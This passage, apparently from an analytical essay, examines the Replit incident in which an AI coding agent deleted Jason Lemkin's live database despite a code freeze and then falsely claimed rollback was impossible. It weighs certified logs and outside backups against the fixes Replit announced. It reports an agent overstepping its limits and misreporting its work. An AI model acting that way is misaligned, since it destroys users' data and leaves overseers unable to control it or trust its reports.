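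A copy of the database held by another company would probably have helped Lemkin more than a certified log. It would have let him disprove the agent's claim without trusting Replit and recover the data even if Replit's own backups had failed. A list of available backups next to the chat might have corrected the agent's claim nearly as well. Replit would have controlled that list, but it had no reason to hide a working backup from an angry customer.

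A certified log could have proved that Lemkin ordered the freeze, but neither a certificate nor an outside copy would have stopped the deletion. The freeze was an instruction in a conversation, and the agent could still change the live database. The changes Masad announced deal with that cause. Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, and it was working on a mode in which customers could plan with the agent without letting it touch their code.

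There is less public evidence on Replit than on Philadelphia. It consists mainly of Lemkin's posts and screenshots and Masad's reply, which promised a postmortem. Those posts show that the agent was wrong about the rollback. They don't include the platform's command log, so an outsider can't tell whether the agent's account of the minutes before the deletion was any more accurate.
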